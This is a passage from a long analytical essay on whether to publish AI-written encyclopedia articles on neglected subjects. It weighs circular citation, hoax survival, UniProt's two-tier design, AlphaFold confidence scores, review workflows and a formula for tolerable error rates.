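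Trending searches are a poor guide to neglected subjects, and about half of those in the study were about sport. Checking claims one by one also misses important omissions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of health searches, cites an audit in which the vast majority of Overviews on baby care and pregnancy left out basic medical safeguards.

### Circular citation

Circular citation happens when an outside publication copies an unsourced claim from Wikipedia and a Wikipedia editor then cites that publication as the source. The claim now passes Wikipedia's verifiability rule, even though the only evidence for it is an earlier version of the same article. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this "citogenesis" in 2011.

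The New Yorker's *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (Randall, 2014) describes how Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, in July 2008 to say that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". He had made up the name after mistaking coatis for aardvarks on holiday.

The name then appeared on hundreds of websites, in British newspapers and in a book from the University of Chicago Press. In 2014 Wikipedia's article still contained it, with a footnote to a 2010 Telegraph article. A Google search found no use of the name before Breves's edit.

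Copying makes weak evidence look strong. Suppose that three pages each have a 10% chance of being wrong about the Velna's length. If their writers worked independently, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.1%. If two of them copied the third, the chance would be 10%, but a reader who saw only that the pages agreed could not tell which had happened.

AI can speed up this loop. Breves's nickname spread through people who read it, believed it and wrote about coatis, but a program can reword a Wikipedia article as a new web page in seconds. An editor looking for a source may then find that page and have no reason to suspect that its facts came from Wikipedia.

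### How long false claims survive

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that editors had identified as hoaxes. Editors caught about nine in ten within a day, but roughly one in a hundred lasted more than a year, and a few of those attracted many links from other websites. In a test, people shown a hoax beside a genuine article picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

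The survival figures are probably too optimistic because they leave out undiscovered hoaxes. They also cover whole articles, which volunteers check when somebody creates them.

A single false sentence in a real article may be a better comparison for AI errors. For *Early Response to False Claims in Wikipedia*, Magnus (2008) inserted 36 invented claims into articles on well-known philosophers. Between a third and a half were gone within 48 hours, and Magnus then removed the rest, so the study can't show how long they would have lasted. An article on the Velna would have far fewer attentive readers than one on a famous philosopher, so a mention of an invented Ottoman bridge would probably last much longer.

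### AI-generated news sites in Wikipedia's footnotes

In November 2026, the French news outlet Next and Wikimedia France, an association that supports Wikipedia, announced they would work together to remove AI-generated news sites from the encyclopedia's references. According to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), they had found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 sites that Next considers largely AI-generated.

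In *IA et faux médias*, Truong (2026) reports that Next's list has grown from 1,000 French-language sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000. Next's staff identify the sites by eye, but Wikipedia's volunteers found no false positives when they checked an earlier list of just over 800 sites that the encyclopedia cited. The share of French people who visited at least one of the 250 most popular sites rose from 25% in October 2025 to nearly 40% in April 2026.

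The 30,000 references affect at most about 1% of the French edition's roughly 2.7 million articles. A sentence that cites such a site may still be true, because the site may have paraphrased an accurate newspaper report, which an editor can cite instead. On a neglected subject, there may be no newspaper report to find, and the site may have taken its facts from Wikipedia itself.

Throughout December 2026, volunteers are cleaning up the references to 31 of the sites, one a day. At that pace, cleaning up all 2,187 would take six years, though the most cited sites probably account for a large share of the references. Next and Wikimedia France also want to block new references to these sites.

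Chatbots also cite AI-generated pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos took the pages they could read from those the four chatbots cited, and Pangram classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true share may be higher, because Pangram missed about 31% of a sample of articles from sites that journalists had reported as AI-generated.

### When a good article displaces worse pages

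Good pages on neglected subjects benefit from the lack of competition, just as bad ones do. Golebiewski and boyd argue that search engines can't clean up some data voids until somebody publishes new material, because they can only rank what exists. A Wikipedia editor who wrote three accurate sentences about the Velna, with a footnote to the government survey, would give search engines and chatbots a better page to use. The article would also benefit from Wikipedia's high search ranking from the start.

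This is plausible, but none of the studies above tested it by adding sourced articles on neglected subjects and checking whether chatbots' answers changed. Germain's experiment suggests the effect could be quick, since a chatbot can pick up a true page as easily as a false one.

The new article might not replace the old pages completely. AI Overviews typically cite about eight pages, and nearly 30% of the sites they cite don't appear on the first page of ordinary results. If five websites had copied the figure of 32 kilometres from the geographic database, a chatbot might retrieve them alongside the new article and repeat the more common figure. A footnote citing the survey gives a careful reader or chatbot a reason to prefer 23 kilometres.

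A poor article also benefits from Wikipedia's search ranking. Suppose the government had put its survey online, and it was the first result for the Velna. An AI-written article that wrongly gave the length as 28 kilometres would probably push the survey down the page, and some chatbots would start giving the wrong figure. If the first result had been an AI-generated travel site, the same article might be no worse than what it displaced. Anyone thinking of adding an article can search for the subject first to see what it might displace.

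## Labels, separate tiers and checks before publication

An unchecked AI article on the Velna can mislead readers, chatbots and later editors because it looks just like a checked one. Editors could label it, keep it apart from checked articles, or check it before publication. Each choice changes how much accuracy a reference work loses for a given gain in coverage. Biologists have tried these approaches on a much larger scale than any encyclopedia has, and have measured some of the results.

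### Reviewed and unreviewed proteins

Laboratories can cheaply read the order of the amino acids that make up a protein, but finding out what the protein does takes experiments, so most known proteins have no experimental description. UniProt, the main public reference work on proteins, therefore has two tiers, as Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) explain in *UniProt*. Expert curators evaluate every entry in one tier, Swiss-Prot, while programs write the entries in the other, TrEMBL.

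In January 2026, UniProt (2026) counted 574,627 reviewed entries in Swiss-Prot and about 202.6 million automatic entries in TrEMBL, or roughly 350 automatic entries for each reviewed one. The November release added 332 entries to Swiss-Prot, according to Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026).

UniProt keeps the label in its download files, where the line above each sequence begins with "sp" or "tr", depending on the tier. *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* adds that the records show whether each piece of information came from a publication, a rule for copying descriptions between proteins, or an algorithm.

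Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, compared error rates between the tiers. They chose 37 families of enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) whose functions were known from laboratory experiments. They then tested 7,255 database entries that assigned a protein to one of these families, checking, for example, whether the protein had the amino acids that the reaction needs. Swiss-Prot had almost no wrong entries for most families. In TrEMBL and two other largely automatic databases, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63%, depending on the group of enzymes.

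These rates don't apply to proteins in general. Schnoes and colleagues picked difficult groups, in which similar enzymes do different jobs, and their data date from 2005. Swiss-Prot concentrates on the proteins that scientists have studied most, which are easier to describe correctly. But the problem continued after 2005. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* describes laboratory tests of 122 proteins from a single enzyme class, which suggested that at least 78% of the proteins in that class might be wrongly described.

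In about 85% of the errors that Schnoes and colleagues found in one database, the entry named a particular reaction when the evidence showed only that the protein belonged to a broad group. They recommend naming only the broad group in such cases, which gives users less detail but fewer false statements. The equivalent for the Velna is a three-sentence stub.

When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the wrong entries, 96% still had the same description. Anyone can correct a Wikipedia article, but some of these databases are archives in which only the laboratory that submitted an entry can correct it (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022, *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*).

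### Copying from copies

Programs often give a new protein the description of a similar one already in the database. If that description is wrong, the new entry is wrong too, and later entries may copy it. In *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005) used a probability model to study these chains of errors in databases with several levels.

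A much simpler model shows why the levels matter. Suppose a database starts with entries that experts have verified and then grows by copying. Even when the original is right, a copy goes wrong with probability *e*, because similar proteins can have different functions. If programs copy from any existing entry at random, a new entry is correct only if the original was correct and the copying worked. The share of correct entries therefore keeps falling as the database grows. By the time it is *g* times its original size, the share is about

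g^(−e)

If programs copy only from the verified entries, the share is

1 − e(g − 1)/g

With a 10% chance of error per copy, the results are:

| Growth of the database | Copying from any entry | Copying only from verified entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 79% correct | 91% correct |
| 100 times | 63% correct | 90% correct |
| 1,000 times | 50% correct | 90% correct |

Both databases have the same number of entries and copy equally reliably, so the difference comes only from their design. The comparison slightly overstates the verified tier's accuracy, because the closest verified protein may be less similar to the new one, which would make copying riskier. But even if the risk of a copying error doubled to 20%, about 80% of the entries would be correct after the database grew a thousandfold.

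Real databases show signs of such chains. Schnoes and colleagues found that almost none of the relevant entries submitted to one database in 1993 were wrong, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. Wrong entries also tended to appear near older ones with the same mistake. The records didn't show which entries were copied from which, so this evidence is only suggestive.

One of UniProt's main systems for TrEMBL now copies only experimentally verified descriptions. An encyclopedia could similarly let a language model work from outside publications and checked articles, but never from its own unreviewed drafts. A bad article on the Velna could still mislead its readers, but it wouldn't become the source for an article on the valley.

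### Shrinking the automatic tier

UniProt has recently moved much of TrEMBL out of its main database. It forecast in *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (June 2025) that the change would cut the number of proteins by 43% and increase the number of species covered by 34%. Many entries were near-copies from repeated sequencing of the same species, and UniProt now selects one or a few representative sets of proteins for each one.

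In *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026) counted about 126 million entries that had moved to an archive during 2025. Another 59 million were due to follow in 2026, leaving about 141 million. The archive keeps the sequences but not the detailed descriptions, and ordinary searches don't include it.

Neglected subjects lost the largest share of their entries. About 62.5% of the entries for animals, plants, fungi and related organisms were due to stay, compared with 22.6% for archaea, a group of single-celled organisms, and 12.5% for viruses. Some losses were harmless, such as those of tens of thousands of very similar HIV proteins. But the selection favours species with high-quality genomes and formal scientific names, and many archaea known only from environmental samples have neither. Some groups have no entries left in the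 main database. A quality rule can therefore widen a knowledge gap, much as the notability rule does when few people have written about a subject.

### A score on every prediction

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, and the AlphaFold database gives a confidence estimate for each part of a prediction. The database now has more than 241 million predictions, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* cites research in which adding AlphaFold's predictions raised the share of amino acids in human proteins with a known or predicted structure from 48% to 76%.

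Each amino acid in an AlphaFold prediction has a confidence score called pLDDT. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* divides the scores into four bands: very high (at least 0.9), high (0.7 to 0.9), low (0.5 to 0.7) and very low (below 0.5). AlphaFold learned to estimate this score by comparing its predictions with crystal structures determined in laboratories. The score is stored in the same file as the predicted structure, so it is kept when the file is copied or downloaded, but a picture of the structure or a sentence about it in a paper can leave the score out.

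The database's managers also use confidence to decide what to display. By March 2026 they had predicted about 30 million protein complexes, which are groups of joined proteins. They put 1.7 million high-confidence predictions in the main database and planned to offer another 18 million less certain predictions only as a list and for bulk download, according to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*. Specialists can still use the less certain predictions, but casual visitors are unlikely to come across them.

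A confidence score doesn't show whether a prediction is out of date. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025), in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, found that 631 of the 20,504 full-length human entries conflicted with UniProt's June 2025 release. The database had fallen several years behind UniProt but has since caught up with that release, according to Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025) in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*.

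Encyclopedias can't easily copy this method. AlphaFold could be trained to estimate its own accuracy because laboratories had already determined many structures, but there is no comparable set of correct answers about obscure rivers. A language model's own confidence is also a poor guide to its accuracy on such subjects.

### Warning banners

Wikipedia's editors already put banners on articles with problems, including one for text that may come from a language model. Adding a banner takes seconds, but readers learn only that something may be wrong, not which sentence, so they may ignore the warning or distrust the whole page.

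Banners are also easy to lose. A Wikipedia banner is a template, separate from the article's sentences, and common tools for extracting plain text discard templates. A training set made with these tools, or a website that copies only the prose, would contain the article without the warning. A search engine or chatbot that reads the full page could pass the warning on, but it doesn't have to.

Protein databases lose warnings in the same way. Schnoes and colleagues found that entries often dropped the words "domain" or "superfamily" when they reused a description from another database. The label "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" had described a part shared by many different enzymes. Without the qualifier, it appeared to describe one enzyme that catalyzed both reactions, and no such enzyme exists in that group.

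A warning is more likely to stay with a claim if both are in the same sentence. An article could state that "an unchecked geographic database gives the Velna's length as 32 kilometres". Anyone who copies the whole sentence also copies the warning, though a summary may still shorten it to "32 kilometres". The prose becomes clumsy if every sentence needs a warning.

### Hidden drafts and approval queues

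The English Wikipedia has a separate area for drafts, whose pages carry an instruction asking search engines not to list them. Far fewer people can see an error there, but most of the benefit is lost too, because ordinary readers still lack an article on the subject. Few of them will find the draft and improve it, so it does little to help a fuller article develop.

An instruction to hide a draft works only on programs that follow it. A search engine may leave the page out of its results, but another crawler can still copy it, and a chatbot given the address may be able to read it. If another site reprints the draft without the instruction, search engines can list that copy.

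An approval queue keeps text from readers until somebody accepts it. Newcomers' articles on English Wikipedia go through one, and German Wikipedia holds back new users' edits until an experienced editor has looked at them. Approval on German Wikipedia mainly means that the edit contains no obvious vandalism, so the footnotes in an approved edit may not support the text. Reviewers of AI drafts would need to check the footnotes too, which would take much longer.

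Requiring approval before publication takes reviewers' time, and the queue grows if drafts arrive faster than people can review them. If 100 arrive each month and reviewers can handle 30, 840 will be waiting after a year. The backlog frustrates contributors, but unread drafts mislead far fewer people than they would as live articles. Approval also depends less on labels than the other measures do, because anyone who copies the published encyclopedia gets only approved text.

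Since 24 September 2026, the English edition has also warned people who paste chatbot text into its visual editor, as 林 reports. The editor recognises longer passages from services such as ChatGPT and Claude by information that comes with the pasted text. The contributor can remove the passage, or keep it and give a reason. The check takes no work from reviewers, but pasting the text through another program first may strip out the information. Readers do not see the warning.

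### Checking each claim against its source

Alaexis's *AI Source Verification* offers Wikipedia editors a tool for checking citations. When an editor clicks a footnote, a language model compares the claim with the source and reports whether the source supports it fully, partly or not at all. According to 林, Ellia Lebleu, the volunteer who traced the beetle's footnote, says such tools still make mistakes.

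In tests, this kind of checking has ranged from excellent to worse than guessing. The model that checked Google's AI Overviews got 98 of 100 verdicts right, but most of the claims were supported, so approving every claim would probably have scored about 89. Models can also be good at reading a document they are given. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo answered eight questions about journal articles with 86% to 98% accuracy.

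Models did far worse when asked whether a reference was genuine. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on 50 valid and 50 invalid references and let them search the web. Their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model scored 56% by rejecting almost everything, including 88% of the valid references. Looking up the title in a library catalogue would be a better check.

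A harder problem arises when a model writes a claim from memory and then attaches a relevant source. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested this by altering source passages to remove the answer a model remembered, then scoring the model's claims with a program that judges whether one text supports another. For one model, the program could distinguish claims written from memory and claims based on the passages about 53% of the time, where 50% is guessing. Three other checking programs also failed.

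A word search would have done much better. The cited passage contained the stated value for 96.5% of the claims based on the passages and for none of the 35 written from memory. If an article gives the Velna's length as 32 kilometres and cites the government survey, searching the survey for "32" would show whether the figure is there. A search works for numbers, names and dates, but not for a claim that the river "shaped local life". The test used small models, and today's best chatbots may be better checkers.

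Even an imperfect tool can save time. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 claims lack support, and a tool flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Reviewers would check 205 claims instead of 1,000. After they removed the unsupported ones, 30 would remain among the 795 claims the tool passed, or about 4% instead of 15%. These error rates are invented, and a tool that fails on claims written from memory would miss many more unsupported claims.

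The tool's verdict helps later readers only if somebody records it. One proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers discuss software, would store the verdict in an invisible template around the sentence. A short code calculated from the sentence's wording would let later scans detect whether anyone had changed it. The template would stay in the article's source code, but text extractors would probably discard it, as they do banners. Removing the unsupported sentence avoids this problem.

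Scientific American describes SIDE, a tool that suggests replacements for poor citations. In a test with Wikipedia users, 21% preferred its citations, 10% preferred the existing ones and 39% had no preference. The tool may not help with a neglected subject, because there may be no better source.

### Who does the checking

Human review is the most reliable of these checks, but its quality depends on the material the reviewer has. Wiki Education requires anyone whose text is flagged to quote their sources, so the reviewer has two short passages to compare. It reports that 87% of the instructors who received alerts about flagged text and answered a survey found the alerts somewhat or very useful. It is also redesigning its peer review so that students check one another's claims against the sources. Mille and colleagues' tool helps by putting a plain rule-based draft beside the language model's.

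UniProt is testing language models that write first drafts for its curators, and is considering sending drafts to the scientists who wrote the original papers. An encyclopedia could similarly ask a local historian to check an article on a nearby village. Someone who already knows the subject can spot an error such as an invented railway station without looking it up.

### A budget for 100 drafts

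Whether checking AI drafts saves time depends mostly on how long it takes to reach the sources. Suppose a volunteer group can either check 100 AI drafts or write 20 articles by hand, and each article has 20 claims. If writing an article takes eight hours, including research, 20 articles take 160 hours. The eight hours are a guess, slightly below the nine that OKA's translators needed per article.

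Each AI draft needs 30 minutes for reading and formatting, plus the time to check its claims. I assume three situations:

- The draft comes with the supporting passage under each sentence. Comparing them takes one minute per claim, one claim fails, and removing it takes five minutes.
- The sources are online, but the reviewer has to find the passage. This takes six minutes per claim. Six claims fail, and removing each one and repairing the text takes five minutes.
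- The sources are in libraries or foreign languages. Checking takes 15 minutes per claim. Six claims fail, and the reviewer spends 30 minutes looking for a replacement source for each.

| Situation | Time per draft | Time for 100 drafts | Drafts checked in 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages supplied | 55 minutes | 92 hours | about 175 |
| Sources online | 3 hours | 300 hours | about 53 |
| Sources hard to reach | 8.5 hours | 850 hours | about 19 |

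*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature* cites a study in which sources did not support about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search, which matches the failure rate of six claims in 20. Newer models may do better, but most of the articles Wiki Education flagged were much worse.

With online sources, checking all 100 drafts takes nearly twice as long as writing the 20 articles. But in the 160 hours needed to write those articles, the group could finish 53 drafts with about 14 supported claims each, or roughly 740 claims, compared with 400 in the handwritten articles. The other 47 drafts would have to stay hidden until someone had time to check them. When the sources are hard to reach, the group does slightly better by writing the articles itself, as Wiki Education's experience would suggest.

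Checking a sample of claims would take less work. If a reviewer picked five of the 20 claims at random and rejected the draft if any failed, a draft with six bad claims would pass only about 13% of the time. A draft with one bad claim would pass 75% of the time, and readers would see that claim with nothing to distinguish it from the other 19.

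## When an error-prone article is better than none

Even careful reviewers miss some errors, so anyone who publishes AI drafts has to accept some. The acceptable error rate depends on how much readers gain from a true claim and lose from a false one. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about how to weigh that gain against that loss, and their work leads to a simple formula.

### Believing truth and avoiding error

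In 1877 the English philosopher W. K. Clifford argued that it is always wrong to believe something without sufficient evidence. The American philosopher William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that we have two duties, to know the truth and to avoid error, which he called "two separable laws". Dorst points out in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* that a person could fully satisfy the first by believing everything and the second by believing nothing. The equivalent for an encyclopedia would be to print every sentence a chatbot produced or to print nothing.

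James thought Clifford's rule came from an exaggerated fear of being fooled, and compared it to a general telling soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. This argument supports rough articles only for choices that cannot wait, such as when a farmer has to sow this week or miss the rains. When nothing important depends on having an opinion, James advised waiting for the evidence. James's example was theories of the newly discovered X-rays, and the same advice surely applies to the length of the Velna.

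James was also defending people's right to take risks with their own beliefs. An editor who publishes an error-prone article takes that risk on behalf of its readers, most of whom won't know about it. But refusing to publish also makes the choice for them, and some would have preferred an imperfect article. James similarly argued that scepticism avoids error only by accepting the risk of missing a truth.

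### More than reliability

Goldman (1999), in *Social Epistemology*, proposes judging social practices by whether they leave people with more true beliefs than the available alternatives would. By this test, an encyclopedia could be less accurate than its rival sentence by sentence and still be better to have. Elsewhere, Goldman set out five standards for such comparisons, and Thagard (1997), in *Internet Epistemology*, used them to assess the early web. The last column applies them to AI articles.

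| Standard | What it measures | An unchecked AI article on a neglected subject |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The share of the resulting beliefs that are true | Usually worse than a sourced stub |
| Power | How well it helps people answer the questions that interest them | Often better than a stub |
| Speed | How quickly people get true answers | Very good, if the answers are true |
| Efficiency | How little each true answer costs | Good for the writer, poor for anyone who checks it |
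| Fecundity | How many people gain true beliefs | Limited by a small readership |

Thagard uses the printing press as an example of an imperfect but valuable technology. Printers were selling horoscopes soon after Gutenberg's Bible, well before anyone printed astronomical observations, but the press still helped knowledge far more than it harmed it. The comparison is slightly too favorable to AI articles, because a press could reproduce a text many times without adding new mistakes, while a language model can add mistakes to every article it writes.

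Fallis (2008), in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, accepted that Wikipedia might be slightly less reliable than Encyclopædia Britannica, but argued that its size, speed and free access probably outweighed this. Fallis also argued that Wikipedia should be compared with the free websites people would otherwise have used, since few would have gone to a library. The reliability readers need depends on what they will do with the information, so a source good enough for idle curiosity may not be good enough for choosing a medical treatment.

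Two parts of this defence are weaker for AI articles. In 2008 the alternative to a Wikipedia article was searching other websites, many of them poor, but a chatbot can now produce much the same text as the AI article. Fallis also reasoned that errors on rarely visited pages do little harm because few people read them. That was reasonable at the time, but chatbots now repeat the contents of those pages to people who never visit them.

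### How many errors are too many

Suppose that a reader gains *b* from believing a true claim and loses *h* from believing a false one. If a share *e* of an article's claims is false, the average claim is worth

(1 − e)b − eh

This is positive, and the article is better than a blank page, when

e < b/(b + h)

If a false belief does four times as much harm as a true one does good, an article does more good than harm only if fewer than 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of its claims are false. If a false belief does 99 times as much harm, the limit is 1%.

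In *Jamesian epistemology formalised*, Pettigrew (2015) applies the same reasoning to a single person's beliefs, giving a true belief a reward and a false one a penalty. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2, believing something makes sense only if its probability is at least two-thirds. The chance of error is then at most one-third, the same limit the formula gives for *b* = 1 and *h* = 2.

Pettigrew's analysis also suggests why *h* should be larger than *b*. If a false belief does no more harm than a true one does good, the scoring gives no reason to avoid believing both a statement and its opposite. An encyclopedia run on that basis could print both that the Velna is 23 kilometres long and that it is not, since one of the two must be true and the other would do no more harm than the true one did good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic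 Norms* describes giving more weight to falsehoods as a kind of epistemic conservatism.

If the subject already has a stub, the limit applies only to the claims that the AI text adds. Suppose the beetle has a stub of three true claims, and the AI version includes those among its 15 true claims and also has five false ones. If *b* is 1 and *h* is 2.5, the limit is about 28.6%. The AI version is 25% false, so it is better than no article, with a total value of 15 − 12.5 = 2.5. But the stub is worth 3, so replacing it would make the article worse. Of the 17 claims the AI version adds, five are false, or about 29.4%, which is slightly over the limit.

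### Later costs, and what a chatbot would have told the reader

The formula so far covers only the people who read the article. A false claim can also mislead users of chatbots and search engines, get into training data and take up later editors' time. Call that extra cost *d* per false claim. Publishing the article may also discourage somebody from writing a better one, which costs *k* for every claim, true or false. The limit becomes

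(b − k)/(b + h + d)

With *b* = 1 and *h* = 4, the original limit is 20%. Adding *d* = 5 cuts it to 10%, and then adding *k* = 0.2 cuts it to 8%.

There is little evidence for *k*, because the text added to the Spanish city pages had no measurable effect on their long-run growth. *k* is zero for a subject that nobody else would ever have written about.

A better objection to the figure for *d* is that websites and chatbots copy true claims as well as false ones. If copies carry an article's claims to 1.25 times as many people as read the article itself, every false claim does an extra 5 units of harm and every true one an extra 1.25 units of good. The limit then rises to (2.25 − 0.2)/(2.25 + 4 + 5), or about 18%. This objection is strong, but the two kinds of claim are not quite alike, because copying a verifiable claim only makes it easier to find, while a claim that a model invented did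 not exist until somebody published the article. The realistic limit in this example is probably between 8% and 18%.

Many readers would otherwise have asked a chatbot, so the article should get credit only for what it adds. Suppose that the chatbot would have given them the truth about a share *t* of the article's claims and a falsehood about a share *f*. Its answer is worth

a = tb − fh

per claim, and the limit for the article becomes

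(b − a − k)/(b + h + d)

Suppose the chatbot would have told the reader half of what is in the article, with *d* at 5 and the other values unchanged. If it made no mistakes, *a* is 0.5 and the limit falls from 8% to 3%. If it also got 10% of the claims wrong, *a* is only 0.1 and the limit is 7%. If it got 20% wrong, its answer did more harm than good, and the limit rises to 11%. An article is therefore most useful where chatbots do badly, which includes many neglected subjects.

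This calculation assumes that the article and the chatbot make separate mistakes. If the article came straight from the chatbot the reader would have asked, only the later harms remain, so the article isn't justified for that reader, however low its error rate.

### A river, a living person and a farm

The values below are invented. In each row, a typical true claim (or a correct guide, in the last row) is worth 1, so the values can't be used to compare the importance of different rows.

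| Subject | *h* | *d* | *k* | *a* | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minor river | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20% of claims |
| A living person | 99 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3% of claims |
| A farming guide | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 13% of guides |

A wrong length for the river Velna harms hardly anyone directly, so most of the harm comes from copies of the error. One of the six facts in the database bot's article is wrong, or 17%, which is just within the 20% limit. Wikipedia supported half the claims in GPT-5's descriptions of the least-known rivers. Those descriptions would fail if more than two in five of the other claims were false, and nobody knows whether that many were.

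A false accusation in an article about a living person can make them lose their job, and they may never have seen the article. Fallis recalls that Wikipedia's page on the journalist John Seigenthaler linked him to the Kennedy assassinations for more than four months. Even if the limit were an error rate of 0.3%, an article with 30 claims would have about a 10% chance of containing a mistake. Grokipedia's article on Bill Adair had 32 mistakes. If it made 1,000 claims, its error rate would be 3.2%, about ten times that limit.

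Most errors about people are less serious than that, so a single limit for the whole page is crude. Dorst argues that the confidence a person needs before believing something can vary with the claim and the context, and editors could vary the limit in the same way. A wrong graduation year might have an *h* of 4, while a false claim about a crime might have an *h* in the thousands. In practice, that would mean publishing no AI text about crimes unchecked.

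Some people would refuse to weigh benefits against harms when an article is about a living person. Readers get the benefits but the subject bears the harm, and small gains for 10,000 readers may not make up for one person's ruined reputation. The best reply is that leaving someone out can also do harm, because a scientist without a page may be overlooked for a prize or an invitation. But that is a reason to write the biography carefully rather than quickly, since a month's delay usually does little harm.

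The claims in a farming guide depend on one another. If a guide to growing cowpeas has ten steps and a mistake in any one ruins the crop, the guide is useful only if all ten are right. To keep the chance of any mistake below 13%, each step can have an error rate of only about 1.4%. Translation can add errors. Google Translate turned the Fulfulde word for January into June, and a guide with that mistake could lead a farmer to sow five months late.

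In the guide's favour, the farmer has to decide something before the rains come, so leaving a gap in the encyclopedia has consequences too. Fallis notes that software has to work before it can go into an operating system, whereas a false statement can stay on Wikipedia indefinitely without being tested. Farming advice is an exception because the farmer can try it on a small plot first, though a farmer with only one small field may not be able to risk that. Most farmers already follow their neighbours' practice, which may be good, so a guide deserves credit only for improving on it.

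### Whether readers can discount errors they cannot see

The formula assumes that readers believe everything they read. If they treated AI articles with the right amount of suspicion, even a bad article might do little harm.

Goldman reports a mathematical result that supports this. It treats belief as a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Goldman and Moshe Shaked proved that if people know how likely a source is to report something when it is true and when it is false, and update their confidence accordingly, they can expect to end up closer to the truth. This holds even for unreliable sources, as long as their reports are at least somewhat related to the facts.

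Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an Ottoman bridge crosses the Velna. AI articles mention such a bridge 80% of the time when there is one and 40% of the time when there isn't. A reader who knows these figures will raise the estimate to 46% if the article mentions a bridge and lower it to 12.5% if it doesn't. If the bridge exists, the reader's confidence that there is a bridge rises on average from 30% to 39%. If it doesn't exist, the reader's confidence that there is no bridge rises on average from 70% to 74%.

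Now suppose the reader trusts the article too much and thinks it would invent a bridge only 5% of the time. After seeing a bridge mentioned, this reader is 87% sure that it exists. If there is no bridge, the reader's average confidence in the truth falls from 70% to about 60%. The same article helps one reader and misleads the other only because one knows its error rate better.

Magnus (2009), in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, argues that readers have few ways of finding out. Magnus lists five checks that people use on claims they meet online, and thinks that Wikipedia weakens all of them. AI text weakens most of them further:

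- Readers trust a source with a good record. But Wikipedia's quality varies so much that its name says little about any one article.
- They notice whether the writer sounds like an expert. A language model can sound like one on any subject.
- They reject claims that seem absurd. On Wikipedia, other people have already removed the absurd claims, leaving the plausible mistakes.
- They check the parts they already know and assume the rest is as good. But other editors have probably checked those parts too, and a model is most likely to be right about facts that many people know.
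- They compare several sources. On an obscure subject the other sources may be copies.

Magnus illustrates the third problem with a reader who accepts every true claim as plausible and rejects 95% of false ones. If nine out of ten claims were false to begin with, almost a third of those the reader accepted would still be false. A model's mistakes are usually plausible, so the same reader might reject only 20% of them. If 25% of an article's claims were false, about 21% of the remaining claims would still be false after the reader had rejected the implausible ones.

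Fallis had answered an earlier version of this argument. Spelling and grammar mistakes are poor signs of inaccuracy, so readers lose little when editors fix them. Readers can also look at an article's history and discussion page, which a printed encyclopedia doesn't offer. Most importantly, readers who allow for mistakes in general don't need to spot each one. Fallis thought people knew that Wikipedia contained mistakes and were more likely to trust Britannica too much.

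Magnus's worry fits neglected subjects better. People may have a fair idea of how reliable Wikipedia is overall, because they have often read its articles on things they know. That idea comes from well-covered subjects, but they would probably apply it to the Velna too. The page history, which Fallis recommends checking, would show only one edit. A label on the article could correct the reader's estimate only if it gave a realistic error rate, and none is available for most neglected subjects.

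### Adding a falsehood or leaving a gap

Jimmy Wales preferred no information to misleading information, and Fallis notes that epistemologists generally regard having a false belief as the worst outcome. People usually give two reasons for this view. Someone who knows nothing about the river Velna can still look it up, while someone who believes a wrong figure about it has no reason to. Whoever published the figure is also responsible for the error in a way that nobody is responsible for a missing article.

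The second reason is weaker for an institution than for a passer-by. Nobody blames a passer-by for failing to write about a river, but Wikipedia's editors chose their notability rule and know what it leaves out. If they could fill a gap well with little effort and decided not to, they would be partly responsible for the result.

Missing information can also mislead readers. Fallis points out that an article containing only true statements can leave readers with false beliefs if it omits the wrong things. Several studies Fallis reviewed found that omissions were a bigger problem on Wikipedia than errors. A reader who finds long articles on one country's wars and none on its neighbour's may conclude that the neighbour was peaceful.

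A false claim can remain in training data after the article is corrected, whereas a missing article leaves room for a good one. The case for publishing nothing is therefore strongest when someone might soon write a better article, and weakest for subjects, such as some hamlets and beetles, that have gone twenty years without any article.

These concerns don't require a special rule against falsehoods. If errors are harder to escape than ignorance, *h* should be larger, and if they outlast their correction, *d* should be larger. The formula leaves out only the view that publishing a falsehood is wrong whatever its consequences. That view can't be applied strictly, since every encyclopedia contains errors, but it does rule out publishing claims that nobody has tried to check.

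### When silence is unfair

Philosopher Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* describes how people can be wronged as knowers. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word too little credit or, in an extreme case, never to ask for it. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the shared concepts to make sense of their own experience, as women did with harassment at work before it had a name.

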